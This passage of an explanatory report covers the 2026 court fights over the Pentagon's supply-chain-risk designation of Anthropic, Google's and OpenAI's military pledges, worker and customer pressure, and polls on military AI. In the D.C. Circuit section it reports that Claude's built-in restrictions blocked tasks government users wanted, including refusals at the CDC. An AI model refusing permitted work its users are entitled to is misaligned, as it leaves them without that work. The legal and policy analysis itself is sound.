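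The department also skipped safeguards. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record shows that anyone had considered one. An obvious alternative was to use the normal procurement procedures to stop buying Claude. The department objected that this wouldn't deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, but Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules cover subcontractors too.

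The government didn't defend Hegseth's order that military contractors end all business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling every agency to stop using its products, but won against most of the agencies that carried out the instruction.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic fared worse in the Washington case. On 8 April, a panel of three judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agreed to decide the case quickly. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of wartime procurement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). The department reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June, and Anthropic challenged that decision too, according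 to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026).

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. They relied on the facts that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done, and that a recent disagreement over an operation abroad had left the department unsure how Claude would behave.

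The legal question was whether any of this counts as "manipulating" a product. According to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the majority looked at "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

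Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who carry out "intentionally subversive acts" by deceptive means. She didn't see Anthropic as such an actor, so she thought the law didn't authorise the designation. Reason noted that she therefore did not need to decide the free-speech claim. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

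The wording of the law supports both sides in part. The word "maliciously" is attached to only one item in the list, and it would be unnecessary there if every item already required malice, which favours the majority. But if "manipulate" covers any skilful control of a product, it also covers sabotage and malicious functions, and Congress had no reason to list them, which favours Henderson. Evidence of what Congress was worried about could decide between the two readings, and *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that this evidence contradicts the dictionary definitions on which the majority relied.

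Henderson's best argument is about the consequences of the majority's reading. Under that reading, she wrote, a contractor is certain to "manipulate" a product if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Anthropic could hardly enforce its two red lines on Claude Gov, because they were purely contractual. OpenAI is much more able to enforce its limits because it runs its own classifiers. If the department later decided that those limits were unreasonable, the majority's reasoning would apply to OpenAI more easily than it did to Anthropic.

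The majority's reading has a sensible purpose, though. A product that shuts down at the wrong moment can endanger soldiers whatever its manufacturer intended, so an agency responsible for their lives can reasonably care more about what the product does than about why. But the department can already deal with well-meaning suppliers of unsuitable products by buying from somebody else.

### The query about an operation abroad

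Both courts considered an Anthropic executive's question about Claude's use in a military operation, but they gave very different accounts of it.

The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an "ongoing overseas military operation", and concluded that it left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". In the California record, the same episode was a comment to a software vendor. No one tried to stop the use, and Amodei did not object to it.

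Michael wrote in his memorandum that the terms "clearly permitted" the use, which makes it harder to see the incident as a contract dispute. The department can still say that a supplier who raises doubts during one operation may raise stronger ones during the next. That would be a reason to expect an argument, but not to expect Claude to stop, because Anthropic couldn't change a copy that was already installed.

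The majority's case for uncertainty depends much more on the blocked tasks than on the query, because only restrictions inside the model could make Claude itself unreliable in an operation. The blocked tasks are also limited evidence, since they presumably include the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which came from the commercial version of Claude. The department would have needed examples from Claude Gov to show that it was unreliable.

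### One calendar, two conclusions about speech

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026. The department acted only when Amodei rejected its terms. Katsas therefore concluded that it acted because of the refusal, not the speech.

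Lin used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite result. Anthropic's usage limits were also old, but the department first called them a security risk after the disagreement reached the newspapers. She concluded that the publicity had prompted the department to do so.

The dates don't show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. A company that refused in private would be a better test, but there isn't one. The scope of the measures helps a little. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the department's decision to keep Claude out of its own supply chain, which a failed negotiation could explain. Lin also reviewed the order to every federal agency, including agencies with no part in national security, and the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic. A wish to make an example of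 the company explains those two measures much better than a disagreement about weapons and surveillance does. The difference in scope doesn't remove the conflict between the two courts, because Lin also found signs of retaliation in the formal designation.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about fair procedure. Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, because the government showed no urgency. The D.C. Circuit held that the company received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterwards. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that a determination dated 3 March reached it on 19 March.

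### What the courts left undecided

Lin ruled that the government may not punish a supplier for its public criticism, and that the 2010 law doesn't cover an open disagreement over terms. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the 2018 law lets the department exclude a supplier whose restrictions it reasonably sees as a security risk. Neither court ruled on whether an AI model should choose targets by itself or analyse purchased location data about Americans.

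A company can win or lose in court regardless of whether its red line is a good one. If Anthropic had foolishly forbidden the use of Claude to detect incoming missiles, Lin's reasoning would still protect it from retaliation for defending that line in public, and the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would still let the department exclude the company.

The rulings matter to other developers because they affect what a company may lose by refusing. Under Lin's approach, a company that refuses may lose its military contracts. Under the D.C. Circuit's, it may also lose work on other companies' military projects, because the 2018 law allows the department to bar subcontractors. To avoid that, a developer that sells mostly to defence contractors might accept a clause it thinks is dangerous.

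On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that it would grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

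In California, the government appealed against the March order on 2 April, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed against the August judgment.

If the full court adopted Henderson's reading, the department would lose the designation but would not have to buy Claude. It could exclude Anthropic from a contract by requiring "any lawful use" and choosing a supplier that agreed.

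## What the public can see and influence

People outside the government changed what Google did for the military in 2018, and probably what OpenAI did in March 2026. They couldn't see how the military used either company's software, so they objected to what they could learn from news stories, internal rumours or a few sentences of a contract.

| Group | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
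| Voters | Published policies, court rulings and the news | Replace the government at an election |
| Employees | The model, company plans and sometimes the contract | Protest, resign or leak |
| Customers | Published terms and the news | Switch products |
| Investors | Financial reports and company announcements | Press the managers, vote their shares or sell them |
| Journalists | Leaks, interviews and public records | Publish |
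| Campaign groups | Public records and court files | Lobby, sue and organise boycotts |

Employees usually know the most, but those with security clearances are the least free to talk. Voters have the most power but can seldom use it on a single issue. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that their most common fear about AI was losing jobs. Journalists can't stop a military use of AI, but Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 only after journalists had published their reporting.

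In March 2026 the Department of War was planning a working group on AI, privacy and national security. OpenAI described the group's members as leaders from AI labs, cloud providers and the department, and mentioned nobody from outside industry and government.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to Maven Smart System. Google's software picked out objects in drone video for analysts to examine. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees, nearly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

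The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but other companies continued the work, and the military used Palantir's version in Iran.

In February 2025 Google removed its commitments on weapons and surveillance. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

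Google's staff protested again in 2026. On 26 February, more than 100 of them asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for limits like Anthropic's on the military use of Gemini (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). On 27 April, more than 600 asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. The signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents (AFP, 2026, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*). They argued that Google can't monitor its AI on a network with no outside connection, so the only guardrail would be "trust us", as The Next Web summarised it in *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Four days later, the Pentagon named Google among its suppliers for classified work.

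The 600 signatories were well under 1% of Google's workforce. Google also had more to lose than in 2018. According to The Next Web, it had a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract and had already supplied Gemini to three million Pentagon personnel. OpenAI and xAI had signed military deals too, so the military could have used other models if Google had refused.

### What a pledge binds a company to

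American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a company that secretly broke a published pledge might face a lawsuit. But the law doesn't stop a company from openly withdrawing its pledge.

Google's old wording might not have prevented the Gemini deal. A general-purpose model's principal purpose is not to injure people, so Google could have supplied one for office work without breaking the pledge. But if the military had used the model to rank targets, the word "implementation" would have made it harder for Google to argue that it had kept the pledge.

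The pledge still made the policy change visible. Employees could quote it, and reporters could compare the old page with the new one. A company that had never promised anything could have taken the same work and attracted less attention.

Anthropic and OpenAI could also withdraw their red lines, even those written into a contract if the department agreed. To bind itself, a developer would have to give somebody else a right to object. It could, for example, require an independent board to approve any change to a red line, and promise six months' public notice with reasons. Employees would then have time to protest before the new contract was signed. Management could still repeal these rules, but it would have to do so in public.

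### Employees, investors and customers in 2026

Before Anthropic's deadline on 27 February, more than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy of dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI reached its agreement the same day, so the letter didn't unite the companies.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's docket. Investors including the Nathan Cummings Foundation and Omidyar Network supported a similar brief, and 149 former judges, retired senior officers and the American Civil Liberties Union filed separate ones. Anthropic still lost in that court. Investors may also have little power inside a company. At Google, for example, the two founders control more than half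 of the shareholder votes.

Customers reacted faster. On 28 February, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the previous day's rate, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

These figures make the boycott look larger than it was. Lee gives the increase in uninstalls but not their number. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but the total was only about 2% lower than a week earlier, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. The boycott probably made OpenAI worry more about its reputation than about lost revenue.

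### Whether the pressure changed OpenAI's contract

OpenAI signed the contract on a Friday, published part of it on Saturday and announced tighter surveillance terms on Monday. The Decoder attributed the publication to public pressure. Evidence besides the timing suggests that public pressure also influenced the revised terms.

Critics had pointed out over the weekend that the military could buy Americans' location data and analyse it with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied that "we can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", as quoted by Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. Monday's wording explicitly covered purchased data, as critics had asked.

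The critics included OpenAI employees. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment there, publicly called the contract's apparent restrictions "window dressing". Another researcher, Noam Brown, said that the original wording had left too many questions open and that the update addressed them, according to The Decoder. The chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in a memo that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

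The criticism therefore probably led to the revision. The evidence doesn't show whether staff, customers or outside lawyers had the most influence, because they all objected on the same weekend. OpenAI says that it and the department wanted to make their shared principles clear. The department also had to agree to the change, and nobody has published its reasons.

Pressure had less effect on the weapons clause. Critics had attacked it too, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI noted that the revision didn't address it. The department may have been less willing to change it, or OpenAI may not have asked.

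### What surveys have asked

Several organisations that paid for surveys had a position in the debate. The survey firm Morning Consult ran one for ITIF, a technology think tank, which published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). It ran another for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation and published the results as *National Tracking Poll* (2026). A campaign against government surveillance commissioned the poll that Demand Progress published as *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026).

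Pollsters and news organisations also ran their own surveys, including The Economist/YouGov (2026), Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026). Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports an earlier Gallup survey, and Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) gives that survey's sample and dates.

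Words in quotation marks in the table are from the questionnaires, and the rest is shortened.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall), April–May 2025, 3,128 adults | Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% for, 48% against |
| | And if other countries develop them first? | 53% for, 32% against |
| ITIF, 25 February 2026, 1,976 adults | Do companies have a responsibility to limit the use of their products, even if the government disagrees? | 67% yes |
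| | Should AI companies be allowed to restrict use, or have to give the military full access? | 53% restrict, 29% full access |
| ARI, 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | Should a human operator have to approve lethal force by an AI-powered system? | 73% yes |
| | May the government use AI to "continuously track and analyze the communications and movements of American citizens"? | 24% yes, 62% no |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March, 1,251 likely voters | May the government compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations? | 53% no |
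| | And for analysing citizens' personal data? | 66% no |
| The Economist/YouGov, 6–9 March, 1,563 adults | May AI companies restrict military use, or may the military use AI tools as it wants? | 44% restrict, 25% as it wants |
| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Who decides if a company objects to a military use? | Company 42%, compromise 23%, military 17% |
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | 36% support, 51% oppose |
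| | The same for "using AI in surveillance for security purposes" | 45% support, 44% oppose |
| YouGov, 20–22 April, 1,120 adult citizens | Agree with Palantir that AI weapons will be built anyway and that adversaries "will proceed"? | 60% agree, 12% disagree |

Most Americans want a person to approve lethal force. In ITIF's survey, 81% of both Republicans and Democrats said a human should always make the final decision. But supporters of the two parties disagree about who should set the limits. According to YouGov (2026), Democrats favoured letting companies restrict military use by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured military freedom by 47% to 24%.

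### How the wording moves the answers

Support for autonomous weapons in Gallup's polling rose by 14 points when the question mentioned other countries building them. Neither figure is the one true measure of public support, because a person can consistently oppose starting an arms race and support joining one. The version that mentions other countries is arguably closer to reality, because Russia already uses drones that can reportedly choose their own targets.

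ITIF's figure also fell 14 percentage points, from 67% to 53%, when the question included full military access as the alternative. It's easier to agree that companies have responsibilities when the question doesn't mention a tradeoff.

ARI asked about continuously tracking American citizens, while Quinnipiac University asked about surveillance for "security purposes" and didn't say who would be watched. Some of Quinnipiac's respondents may have pictured an enemy base. Quinnipiac also used telephone interviewers and a different sample, so wording may not explain the whole gap between the results.

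Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from, and a question with two options doesn't show how many people want a compromise. When ARI asked what the government should do about a company that refuses these uses, 41% chose negotiating limits or safeguards. Another 12% would force the company to allow the uses, 16% would ban it from doing business in the country, and 31% weren't sure.

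The Palantir statement combines a prediction about weapons, a claim about adversaries and a jibe at "theatrical debates" in a single question. Someone who agrees that the weapons are coming may still want a person to approve each strike, so the 60% doesn't contradict the 73%.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, not at all appropriate, to 7, completely appropriate. A system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" received the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The question described it as a "defense system", and an offensive weapon would probably have scored lower.

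People's general view of AI predicted their support for the six military uses much better than moral opposition to lethal autonomy did. Many people apparently judge military AI with much the same attitude they have to chatbots. Across the six uses, the standardised association with support was 0.63 for seeing AI as beneficial and −0.02 for moral opposition. Moral opposition had a stronger association with support for the fully autonomous system, at −0.17.

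### What could be disclosed

OpenAI's revision is good evidence for publishing contract limits, because critics could identify the gap only after seeing the clause. OpenAI has said that government rules forbid it to publish the whole contract because the system is classified. Yet it published the clauses on weapons and surveillance, so at least some limits can be public. Nolan reported that outside analysts and OpenAI employees proposed letting independent lawyers read the full text and share their analysis with concerned staff. The lawyers could say whether an unpublished clause undermines the published ones without revealing its text.

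The department and its suppliers could also publish the number of exceptions they grant each year, because a ban with many exceptions is weaker than it looks. They should also publish which limit each exception affected and how long it lasted, since one exception could cover a single test or a whole war.

Incident counts are harder to interpret, since a supplier that never looks for breaches will report none. The counts would need to include the number of requests checked. Even then, an auditor who finds no breaches in 3,000 random requests can't rule out a rate of nearly one in 1,000. If the military sent a million requests a day, that rate would mean almost 1,000 breaches a day.

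Similar figures are already public in intelligence work. American agencies publish the number of foreigners they target each year under Section 702, which now exceeds 200,000. Companies may report in bands, such as 0 to 499, how many secret demands for data they receive.

The security objection is that an enemy can learn from published limits and numbers. If it knows that an operator must approve every strike, it may jam the operator's link. This risk is more serious for detailed technical limits, such as how long a drone waits for approval before it turns back. Those should stay secret, but Directive 3000.09 and OpenAI's clause on weapons are already public. A sudden rise in exceptions might also reveal that an operation is coming, but publishing annual figures in wide bands after a delay would remove most of that risk.

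### How much weight public opinion should have

Public opinion is a poor guide to technical detail. In ITIF's survey, 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the department. Probably few of those who want a human to approve lethal force were thinking of a ship's missile defence, and survey answers can't determine what error rate to permit for such a system or how to word its exemption from human approval.

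Public opinion should count for more on whether the government may build files on law-abiding citizens, because that is not a technical question. But a poll should carry less weight than a vote in Congress, where members have to hear objections and defend a specific text.

Another weakness of pressure on companies as a form of public oversight is that neither the executives nor the people pressing them were elected. According to Kahn, Altman said he was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to voters. Google's 600 signatories and ChatGPT's former users can reasonably refuse to build or buy something, and they can expose a bad clause, but they don't speak for the country. The public doesn't have an obvious substitute in mind. When asked whom they trusted most to make decisions about AI, 22% of ITIF's respondents chose an independent scientific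 or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% weren't sure.
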